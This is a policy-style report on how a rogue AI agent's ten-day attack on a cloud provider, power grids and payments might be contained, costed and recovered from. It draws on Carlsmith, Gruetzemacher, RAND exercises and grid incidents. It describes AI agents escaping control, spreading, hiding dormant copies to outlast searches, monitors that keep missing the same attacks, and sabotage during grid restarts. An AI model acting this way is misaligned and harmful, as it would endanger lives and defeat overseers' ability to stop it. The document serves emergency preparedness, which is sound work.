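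The speed of that denial shows that people can limit manipulation by checking claims against other sources. A lie that thousands of people see tends not to last, but a lie to one official who has been told to keep it secret could last much longer. Public lies would also be harder to correct if the AI had taken down the channels people use to check them.

The Sociable quotes RAND's report as saying that a capable adversary might use several of these methods together, and notes that a pathogen might then not need to be as lethal to cause extinction. Combining methods would also make smaller disasters worse, since a disease would kill more people during a blackout, when hospitals were running out of fuel.

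### The reference events compared

The table also includes the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. It was not caused by an attack, but researchers have estimated that it led to about 90 additional deaths in New York City, many more than officials had counted at the time. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Event or scenario | Type | Deaths | Cost | Duration |
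|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report of White House explosions, 2013 | Observed | None | $136 billion in share prices, quickly recovered | Minutes |
| Ukraine grid attack, 2015 | Observed | None known | – | Hours |
| Blackout in US and Canada, 2003 | Observed | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion in the US | About two days for most people |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Observed | None confirmed | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Mostly days |
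| NotPetya, 2017 | Observed | None confirmed | $1.2–10 billion | Up to about three months |
| Lloyd's grid blackout | Modeled | Higher mortality | $243 billion–$1 trillion | Up to weeks without power |
| Lloyd's payments attack | Modeled | – | $2.2–16 trillion | Recovery by third year |
| COVID-19 | Observed | 15–35 million | $16 trillion in the US | More than three years |
| Second World War | Observed | 70–85 million | – | Six years |

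The costs measure different things, so a difference of two or three times between them means little. NotPetya's are company losses, the Lloyd's payments figure is lost output, and the COVID-19 figure includes the value of lives.

Real cyberattacks have done far less damage than the ones people have modeled. NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion, less than a twentieth of the loss in the ordinary version of the Lloyd's blackout scenario. Any estimate that a failed attempt would cost trillions of dollars through hacking alone therefore relies on a model. Disease and war have already caused losses on that scale, although no AI was responsible.

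### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith is one of the few people who have estimated how often this kind of harm would stop short of a complete takeover. In 2021, he assumed that it would be possible to build strategically capable AI agents by 2070, that developers would have strong incentives to do so, and that safe agents would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to use. On those assumptions, he gave a 65% chance that power-seeking AIs would do more than $1 trillion of damage in total. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

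If that happened, he put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that the power-seeking would stop short. Combining the figures gives three possible outcomes on his starting assumptions:

- a 35% chance that the damage stays below $1 trillion;
- a 39% chance that it exceeds $1 trillion but stops short of permanent disempowerment (0.65 × 0.60);
- a 26% chance of permanent disempowerment (0.65 × 0.40).

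Carlsmith put the chance that all the starting assumptions were true at about 21%. The overall probability by 2070 was therefore about 8% for a failure that caused a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity, and about 5% for permanent disempowerment.

These numbers are one author's judgment from 2021, and he asked readers to treat them as very tentative. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate of existential catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%, without saying which figures had changed. The share of trillion-dollar failures that stop short of permanent disempowerment depends heavily on which ones did. If he had only become more confident that dangerous AI would be built, the share would still be 60%. If the whole increase to 10% came from a higher chance of permanent disempowerment after such a failure, that chance would be about 78%, and only 22% of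 these failures would stop short.

The 60% also differs from the share of takeover attempts that fail, because it covers other outcomes too. Carlsmith adds together the damage from all misaligned power-seeking, so many separate thefts and acts of sabotage could do more than $1 trillion in damage without any AI attempting a takeover. He also considers cases in which people can't remove an AI, or won't accept the consequences of removing it, and end up sharing power with it. These cases would fall within the 60% unless the AI later took over completely, but it would be odd to call them failures.

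His reasons are more useful than the exact figure. He saw a very big difference between doing $1 trillion of damage and disempowering everyone, and thought people might start dealing with the problem properly before it went from one to the other. He also thought that a world that had let AI do that much damage was in serious trouble.

### The cost of stopping the attack

The estimates so far mostly leave out the harm people would do to stop the AI. In May 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries gasoline and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. The attack didn't reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and fuel shortages and panic buying followed across the region. The $4.4 million ransom was small compared with the harm the shutdown caused.

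A government fighting a hostile AI might have to order an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects that a shutdown on the largest scale would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. It could easily do more harm than the attack had done by then.

The Lloyd's grid scenario gives a rough idea of what a smaller deliberate shutdown would cost. If officials cut power to the same 93 million people for as long, much of the scenario's $243 billion loss would still occur, because a shop without electricity loses the same sales whatever caused the outage. A planned shutdown should cost less per person, since it needn't wreck any generators and hospitals may get some notice. But it might have to last longer, because people would be afraid to restore power until they were sure the AI was gone.

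Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for using a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would cause. This is a sensible guard against overreaction, but officials should compare that damage with the harm the measure would prevent, not with the harm already done. Suppose an attack has cost $10 billion so far, will probably reach $1 trillion if nobody stops it, and would end at once if the government imposed a shutdown costing $200 billion. If officials act immediately, the total is $210 billion. If they wait until the attack has cost as much as the shutdown would, the total is $400 billion. However, officials will know much less about the harm a shutdown would prevent than about the harm already done.

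The total damage from a failed attempt depends partly on how frightened people are. An AI that did little harm could still set off a very expensive response, particularly if nobody could tell how far it had spread.

### Harm that continues after the AI is off

Stopping an AI early limits the damage from a blackout that lasts only as long as the AI controls the power grid. If such a blackout costs $20 billion a day, stopping the AI on the second day instead of the tenth saves $160 billion.

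A pathogen is different because it can keep spreading without further action by the AI. If the AI infected 100 people and the number of cases doubled every three days, there would be about 100,000 cases after 30 days and more than 3 million after 45. Shutting the AI down an hour after the release would not change either number. Both would depend on how soon doctors recognized the disease and how people responded. An AI that was active for an hour could therefore kill far more people than one that controlled a cloud provider for ten days.

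Catching an AI before it releases a disease, while it is ordering materials or recruiting people to work in a laboratory, could prevent nearly all of the harm. If the AI were caught just after the release, that would still help investigators identify the pathogen, which might speed up a vaccine, but the disaster could be large.

Other kinds of harm can also outlast their cause. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians then had to repair many of the computers by hand. A generator stays damaged after the attack ends, and two countries that an AI has tricked into fighting may keep fighting after they learn the truth. Of these harms, only the war might grow by itself, as a disease does.

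### An estimate for the ten-day attack

The reference events give a rough range for the cost of the ten-day attack on a cloud provider, power grids and payment systems. The estimates below assume that the AI releases no pathogen and starts no war, and that governments shut down only the provider's data centers.

The best available guide to the death toll is New York's 2003 blackout, which killed about 90 people in a city of 8 million in roughly a day, or about 11 deaths per million people per day without power.

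| Case | Assumptions about cost | Cost | People without power | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | NotPetya and CrowdStrike combined, plus a tenth of the Lloyd's blackout | About $40 billion | 9 million for one day | About 100 |
| Middle | The Lloyd's blackout, plus a tenth of its average payments loss | About $600 billion | 93 million for three days | About 3,000 |
| High | The extreme Lloyd's blackout, plus its full average payments loss | About $4.5 trillion | 93 million for ten days | About 10,000 |

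The middle case seems closest to the story, in which only parts of the systems fail and grid operators take back manual control. But the range is wide enough that the damage could be above or below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar mark. Adding the losses together probably counts some twice, since a shop without power can't also lose sales because its card reader is down. But the blackout figures are in 2015 dollars and cover only the United States, which lowers the total.

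The death estimates are less reliable, and the high one is probably too low. They assume that each day without power is as deadly as the first, but daily deaths would rise as hospitals ran out of generator fuel and homes ran out of clean water. Cold weather would add to the toll. If the tenth day were several times as deadly as the first, the toll would be in the tens of thousands.

Even then, the attack would kill far fewer than the several million people that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives as an example of a catastrophe. It could still meet the paper's alternative standard for a catastrophe, severe disruption to the global social and political order.

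The damage estimate depends more on the assumptions than on the precision of the arithmetic. If governments also cut power to another 93 million people to trap the AI, the middle case would rise from $600 billion to more than $800 billion, and the deaths would roughly double if that shutdown also lasted three days. If the AI had released a disease as harmful as COVID-19 on the first night, at least 15 million people might die, and the death toll would be nearly the same whether technicians took one day or ten to find the last machines.

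## Stopping the attack and making sure it is over

By the end of the ten-day attack, the agent seems to be contained, but the provider's data centers are still off the network, and somebody has to decide when to reconnect them. Gruetzemacher would wait for neutralization, which follows containment as the second step of the response.

### Three classes of containment

In Gruetzemacher's account, an AI operating worldwide depends on data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Some of these are much more harmful to shut down than others, so he sorts containment measures into three classes.

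| Class | What people shut down | In the ten-day attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Particular machines, up to one facility | Engineers cut off the first captured servers |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Governments order the provider's data centers off the network |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Not used |

He expects a big jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably reached many more than two or three.

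For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Against a hostile AI, he recommends deliberate, escalating steps. More senior officials authorize each higher step, which stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. Class 2 would need approval at the highest political level and very strong evidence, and he concedes that the evidence may not arrive in time.

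The ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where a gradual response gives an opponent time to back down. An AI could use that time to spread. Gruetzemacher himself describes a short period in which a capable AI has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. In the ten-day attack, the copies went after the power grids when engineers began cutting connections. Disconnecting the whole provider in the first hour might have prevented the blackouts, but officials would have had to do it on very little evidence.

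### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher's threshold works best when officials compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm it would still prevent. The middle estimate for the ten-day attack was $600 billion, or $60 billion a day if the losses were spread evenly. If disconnecting the provider cost an illustrative $10 billion a day, ten days of disconnection would cost $100 billion. Shortening the attack by two days would save $120 billion, so the disconnection would pay for itself.

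Class 2 is much harder. On the third day, officials consider cutting power to 93 million people, which would cost about $240 billion if the losses resembled those in the Lloyd's blackout scenario. Another seven days of the attack would cost $420 billion, so the shutdown is worthwhile only if it has at least a 57% chance of ending the attack at once. It might fail because large data centers usually have their own generators. By the eighth day, only $120 billion of harm is left to prevent, so the shutdown would cost more than it saved even if it were certain to work.

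This leaves out the chance of something far worse. If officials thought the agent had a 1% chance of causing a $50 trillion disaster, the expected harm would rise by $500 billion. A shutdown that was certain to work would then be worthwhile on either day. The decision about Class 2 can therefore depend on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure.

It would help to agree beforehand on when loss of control should trigger an emergency response, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. The Institute for Security and Technology has since proposed five levels of severity in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The third and fourth levels differ in whether people can still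 reverse the situation, and at the fifth, few options for containment would remain. Officials could use these levels to judge how serious the signs were, but they would still have to decide what to switch off.

### If the AI has spread around the world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and finds none of them reliable.

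One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Ordinary walls weaken the pulse, so data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

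Another option is to shut down the internet, which has no single off switch. The most practical target may be the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably work for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names at all. There would not be time to physically disconnect all of the internet's more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Closing the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but might only slow the AI down. Any shutdown would also leave the AI on machines it already controlled, and people would have to organize the search for it without the internet.

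Vermeer thinks AI tools are more promising, though still speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would hunt it down and delete it. The second kind might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. But its makers could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly for neutralization, because they can't cut off an AI's power or network access as quickly as a direct shutdown can.

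Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centers, the kind of measure that ended the ten-day attack. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide, and it strengthens the case for acting in the short time before an AI spreads that far.

### Why recovery has to wait

Gruetzemacher argues that if people lift the containment while a copy of the AI survives, they are roughly back where they started. Some recovery, such as repairing damaged equipment, can begin while the network is down, but anything that needs the disconnected systems has to wait. At $10 billion a day, keeping the provider offline for two months would cost as much as the whole attack.

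A surviving copy of the AI that is not running could start again when the machines do. Even if no copy survives, a different model could use what the first one left behind, as happened in OpenAI's second incident of July 2026. Investigators would therefore have to look for stolen passwords and altered software as well as the AI itself.

Authorities could be almost certain the attack was over if they never reconnected the affected systems, or if they replaced all the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" so that technicians can examine them before restoring full service.

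### Proving that nothing is left

Technicians cannot prove that every copy of the AI is gone, because a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

Suppose officials initially think there is a 50% chance that one copy survives, and that each search would find it 80% of the time. Repeated searches that find nothing should soon reassure them. But if there is a 10% chance that a surviving copy is somewhere the searches can't reach, their estimate of the chance that it survives will never fall below about 9%, as the last column shows.

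| Searches that found nothing | Chance that a copy survives, if searches can reach everywhere | Chance that a copy survives, if they miss one place in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 22% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 9% |

There is some evidence that AI safeguards have blind spots like this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each check had had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, fewer than one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten. The test used specially designed attacks and involved spotting bad behavior rather than finding dormant copies. Still, it shows that repeating a check may add little if the check keeps missing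 the same things.

Suppose that each search takes a week and costs $70 billion, and that a second attack would cost $600 billion. If the searches can reach everywhere, the first prevents $240 billion of expected harm (50% × 80% × $600 billion), the second $80 billion, and the third only about $18 billion. Officials who believed the searches could reach everywhere would therefore reconnect the provider after two, accepting a 4% risk. If the searches had a blind spot, the real risk would be 12%.

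### Why a quiet period proves less than it does with disease

Health authorities face a similar problem and solve it with a waiting period. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, counting from when the last patient tested negative or was buried. That is twice the 21 days symptoms can take to appear. If anyone else had caught Ebola from a known patient, doctors should have seen a case by then.

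Even this rule can fail. The virus that caused Guinea's 2021 Ebola outbreak was so similar to the one from the epidemic that ended there in 2016 that it had probably survived in a person's body for at least five years.

The rule works because the virus can't choose to stay quiet for longer. An AI might be able to, and it would have no biological limit on how long it could wait. If authorities announced that they would restore the network after 42 quiet days, a surviving copy that learned of the plan could stay quiet until the network was back.

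A quiet period would still be useful, because technicians could fix the flaws that the AI had exploited and an impatient copy might give itself away. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had limited budgets and a test to finish, so several quiet weeks would have been fairly good evidence that none were left. The same silence would be much weaker evidence that an AI with long-term goals was gone, because it might be waiting. Reopening the network one region at a time would limit the damage if an attack resumed, but a patient AI could wait through that too.

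Hardware changes could make a waiting period more useful. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that stop working without valid authorization. If every authorization expired after 30 days, a copy of the AI running on captured chips would have to stop within that time unless it obtained a new one. The copy could remain in storage, but it would need an authorized chip to run again. The think tank says existing versions of the mechanism would need better protection against tampering, and countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips.

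### Emergency plans and legal powers

AI companies would usually be the first to respond. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new rules, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI wants the most serious shutdowns to eventually happen automatically. A company can pause an AI on its own servers this way, but not copies running on somebody else's servers.

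The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, though not because an AI had escaped control. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

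In July, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government a clearer power to stop AI systems. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. According to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*, certain developers would have to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in an emergency. Such an order would help most while the developer still controlled the machines, since in the ten-day attack the agent had locked out the cloud provider's staff.

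TechRound describes a British proposal that would go further by letting ministers turn off data centers as well as AI systems. Eleven members of Parliament backed it as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. No country's powers extend to machines abroad, so Chatham House suggests that a United Nations office could develop procedures for AI incidents that cross borders.

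### What the rehearsals found

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues urged the US government to write plans for specific AI emergencies, decide what would trigger each plan and hold regular drills. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of exercises that RAND began in spring 2025. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times, each with a different group playing senior national security officials advising the president. About a third of the roughly 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

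The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They identified some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

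A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. Many doubted that the United States could respond effectively. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems but did not know which ones those were, whether the government could shut them down, or what harm a shutdown would cause. They also thought the government had no plan for finding the affected systems and turning them off. These opinions came from a short discussion, and RAND did not test an actual shutdown. The scenario ended with the agents still at large, so the participants did not have to decide when it would be safe to turn anything back on.

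## Restoring power, networks and supplies

After officials decide a system is safe to switch back on, engineers still have to get it working. The closest measurements of how long that takes come from cyberattacks by people and one very large accident.

### How long past recoveries took

| Event | What failed | First service back | Normal or near-normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Controls at three power distributors | Within hours | Power within about six hours, remote control after months |
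| Kyiv, December 2016 | One large substation | About an hour | About an hour |
| Maersk, June 2017 | Most of the company's computers | Several days | Ten days for the core systems |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Office computers, then a precautionary shutdown | Five days | Eight days |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Both national grids, by accident | Ten minutes for the first substation | About 12 hours in Portugal, 18 in Spain |
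| Minnesota, July 2026 | Controls at more than 30 water systems | Most of the named cities kept running | No official figure |

In the 2015 attack, hackers took over the control screens of three Ukrainian power distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand. But the hackers had also overwritten the software in devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, which nobody could repair remotely. More than two months later, Kim Zetter reported in Wired that workers still had to operate some breakers manually.

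Staff near Kyiv also restored power by hand in 2016. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had expected this. Their software tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Without the relays, restoring power might have wrecked the substation. The attempt seems to have failed because of a programming mistake. An AI that had read about the case could try the same attack without the mistake.

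When the NotPetya malware hit Maersk, the company had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that keep a list of a company's users and machines and decide who can log in. They copied their data to each other, and Maersk had no other backup of it. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, the malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had knocked offline. Employees flew that server's data to England and used it to rebuild the network. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while staff working by hand kept shipping volumes within about 20% of normal.

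Colonial Pipeline recovered more easily because the criminals never reached its pumps and valves. Staff still had to confirm this, so they inspected the route. They also restored office systems, largely from the company's own backups, and ran one section of the pipeline manually in the meantime. Filling stations stayed short of fuel after the restart because gasoline moves through the pipe at little more than walking pace and takes over two weeks to travel from Houston to New York.

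The official account of the Minnesota attack has few details. The state's technology agency said on July 28, 2026 that a coordinated attack had hit more than 30 community water systems over the previous two days. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) adds details from four cities. Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept the water flowing without some of their automatic controls.

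The agency said it knew of no active requests for residents to change their water use, so either Braham's request had ended by then or the agency hadn't heard about it. The agency has not named an attacker or said how long repairs took. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Tenable suspect a group linked to Iran.

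### How a black start works

Most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. They normally take it from the grid. If the whole grid is dead, engineers have to perform a *black start*, which means restarting it with no outside supply:

1. They start a plant that can run by itself. A hydroelectric station needs little more than a battery and the water behind its dam, and some gas plants can start from diesel generators.
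2. They energize a nearby line and connect a few customers at a time. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and if operators add too much demand at once, the plant trips and they have to begin again. A small working grid of this kind is called an island.
3. They use the island's power to start larger plants, which lets the island grow.
4. They join islands together. Before closing the breaker between two islands, they have to match the voltages and frequencies and bring the alternating currents into step.
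5. They reconnect everybody else gradually.

The fourth step is physically dangerous. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers used only computer commands to destroy a large diesel generator, by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. A hostile AI with access to breakers could do the same during an attack, or wait until engineers were joining islands.

A country with a working neighbor can skip the first step by drawing power across the border. Spain used both methods after the blackout of April 2025, which was an accident. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by Europe's association of transmission grid operators (ENTSO-E), attributes it to many interacting faults in how the grid controlled its voltage. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that it energized its first substation at 12:43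 with power from France, and that a link from Morocco followed at 13:04. By 15:30, Spain also had eight black-start islands running, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power, so it had no neighbor to draw electricity from. PAC World reports that Portugal's grid operator requested black starts from a hydroelectric plant and a gas plant within ten minutes of the collapse. Both plants failed at first, then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26 (ENTSO-E, 2025). A line from Spain, connected at 18:36, sped up the restoration, and Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored shortly after midnight. Spain's was fully restored at about 04:00, and by 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand.

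These plants had staff who had planned for a black start, and nobody was trying to stop them. Even so, attempts to build islands failed in six parts of Spain, and operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the final investigation, says that telephone failures at power plants and local distributors also slowed the work. Operators couldn't see or control much of the solar power that was reconnecting automatically, which made the islands unstable. The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network.

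### When equipment has to be replaced

All those times depend on the equipment still working. The hardest item to replace is the large power transformer, which raises or lowers voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Manufacturers build most of these transformers to order, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes and can be 15 meters tall.

Buyers were already waiting years for large transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers before any attack. In the United States, the wait for a generator step-up transformer, which connects a power station to the grid, passed 160 weeks in early 2026, according to ColoradoBiz. Analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026) put the wait for some high-capacity units at up to four years. Balaraman reports in *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel* that high-voltage circuit breakers took 125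 weeks in late 2025. Waits are shorter in India, at 11 to 24 months depending on voltage, according to NewsX's *India Adds 113,013 MVA grid transformation capacity in FY26*.

Most of that time is probably spent waiting in a manufacturer's queue. CNews' *Парадокс века* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that building a transformer takes only three to six months. A government could therefore order manufacturers to fill a damaged power station's order first, and might have a replacement within a year. Utilities also keep some spares and can route power around a missing transformer.

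This would help much less if an AI destroyed a hundred transformers. If factories could finish ten emergency units a month, the last would arrive about nine months after the first, and customers who had already ordered transformers would wait longer. Adding factory capacity is slow, partly because the cores need a special steel that has only one producer in the United States, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

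In the ten-day attack, the agent only switches parts of the grid off, so power should come back in hours or days. If it had used its access to wreck transformers instead, some cities might have had to ration electricity for a year or more. The agent may have altered what grid operators see on their control screens, so someone has to inspect the equipment in person to find out which has happened.

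### What would still work against an active attacker

Manual operation looks most likely to survive, because a hostile AI can't remotely undo the work of a person turning a handle. Two days after the Minnesota attack began, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts published guidance urging operators to plan how to isolate vital equipment and run it by hand.

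The main limit is staffing. Covering one post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week, so a utility would need 1,200 people to staff 300 substations. Ukraine's distributors managed with crews who still knew how to run the grid manually, but a more automated utility may lack both the staff and the skills. Modern protective relays are also computers, which the Kyiv attackers tried to exploit, so crews would have to test them before relying on them.

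Backups would be less dependable. The server in Ghana survived by luck, and a hostile AI might have searched for it. The AI couldn't reach a physically disconnected backup, but that backup may still contain changes the AI made earlier. If the AI had been inside a bank's network for 60 days before it struck, the bank could fully trust only a backup more than 60 days old. The bank would then have to reconstruct two months of payments from paper statements and other banks' records, which might also be wrong.

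Maersk could buy new computers and hire outside experts because most of the world's suppliers were unaffected. After an attack on many systems at once, hospitals, banks and utilities would compete for the same specialists. Engineers who understand both industrial controls and computer networks are already scarce, as Help Net Security points out, and small water utilities often have none.

Help from other regions depends on how far the attack has spread. Spain had help from France, but if an AI had blacked out every country in Europe, each would have had to rely on its own black-start plants, some of which would probably have failed at the first attempt. This matters less in the ten-day attack, where only parts of several grids go down. Power lines don't carry software, so a country can take electricity from its neighbor while their data networks stay disconnected.

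Communication is probably the weakest point. During a black start, operators tell power plants by telephone when to raise output and when to connect customers. One false instruction in a convincing voice could black out a section of the grid that had taken hours to restore. In 2015, the attackers in Ukraine also flooded a distributor's call center with fake calls so that customers couldn't report outages. An AI could do the same to every emergency line in a country, and answer some of the calls itself. Operators could protect themselves with separate telephone lines, code words agreed on paper and a rule of always calling back before acting, though each would slow them down.

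Much repair work now also relies on AI. Engineers use it to search records for signs of a break-in and to write scripts that rebuild thousands of machines. In the ten-day attack, some of those tools would run in the data centers that governments have disconnected. Others might come from the same developer as the agent, and technicians would have good reason not to use them on a power grid. AI tools that run on isolated machines could replace some of these if a utility had prepared them beforehand. Otherwise technicians would have to read the records themselves. Maersk's staff rebuilt its systems in ten days before such tools existed, but they had only one company to repair, so ten days is not a safe estimate here.

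### Food after a long outage

A blackout lasting days mainly disrupts food deliveries, but one lasting months would also shrink the next harvest, because farms depend on fuel, pesticides and fertilizer from factories that need electricity. *The fragile state of industrial agriculture*, by Moersdorf and colleagues (2024), estimates that a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would cut yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat by 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop. Losses would be larger in later years, once farmers had used up their stocks, reaching up to 48% according to ALLFED's *Catastrophic risks to food*.

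*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how those later losses would affect trade. It uses 2022 data to build a network of countries linked by trade flows, and covers the same four crops, which supply about 60% of the world's calories. When a country's yield falls by 30%, the model cuts all its exports by 30%, and no country finds new suppliers.

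Most countries lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. Wheat imports usually fall by 20–30%, although some African and European countries lose 40–60%. Soybean imports fall by roughly 20–40%. The harm is fairly even because farmers almost everywhere use industrial inputs, and most countries keep trading with the same partners. Jehn and colleagues modeled a nuclear war that darkened the sky and cut wheat yields by a similar amount. In that scenario, most countries lost 50–100% of their imports because the cold ruined harvests in the biggest exporting countries.

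The assumption about exports is probably too optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of wheat, eats 60 million and exports 40 million. If its harvest falls by 35%, in the model it still exports 26 million tonnes, which leaves only 39 million at home. A government facing hunger would be more likely to keep the full 60 million and export 5 million, a cut of nearly 90%. But people could eat much of the grain that now goes to livestock, which Jehn and colleagues describe as a useful reserve.

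Jehn and colleagues also leave out prices and the wider effects of losing industry, such as ships without fuel. Their figures are for a world that has been without power nearly everywhere for more than a year, far worse than the ten-day attack. After ten days, the grain would still be in the silos, and the urgent problems would be moving it and paying for it. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start preparing for emergency shutdowns, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but he says no government has acted on that work.

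### An order of restoration for the ten-day attack

The order below starts with whatever the later steps depend on and ends with the systems that would help the agent most if it were still running. The early steps can begin during the attack. The order is a judgment based on the cases above, and nobody has tested it.

| Step | What to restore | Why it comes here | Closest past measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
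| 1 | Separate voice links and a clear chain of command | Crews need instructions they can verify | Spain and Portugal, where failed telephones slowed the restart |
| 2 | Electricity, with remote control disconnected | Almost everything else needs it | Hours to a day if equipment is intact |
| 3 | Water, hospitals and fuel supplies | Lives depend on them, and generators and trucks need fuel | Minnesota for water, Colonial for fuel |
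| 4 | Food deliveries, with cash or written credit | Food exists, but shops can't take cards | Maersk, which moved most of its cargo by hand |
| 5 | A small set of clean computers to rebuild the rest | Each later repair copies from them | Ten days at one company |
| 6 | Payments and other networks, one section at a time | A mistake then affects only one section | None |
| 7 | The cloud provider's data centers | The agent ran there | None |

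Gruetzemacher lists governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as the most important things to restore, assuming that society is otherwise well prepared. In this attack, most of the digital infrastructure should be restored later than his list suggests, because the agent used it to spread. He also observes that power could come back while networks stay off, and that people might need to disable the networks first. Steps 2 to 4 rely on this. Life would be inconvenient, but people would have light and water while technicians searched for surviving copies of the agent.

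Payments are the hardest item to place in the sequence. Shops can extend credit for about a week, but wholesalers and truck drivers will want money, so delaying step 6 for a month might itself cause shortages. The government could reduce that risk by guaranteeing payment for essential goods and settling the accounts later. Restoring payments on a suspect network would be quicker, but could let the agent pay people to help it.

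Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery should leave people able to change course and respond to another incident, and should not concentrate power. If a government handed the whole grid to one company's software, electricity would return sooner but the grid would be easier to attack next time. Utilities should therefore keep the manual controls and separate telephones after the emergency ends.

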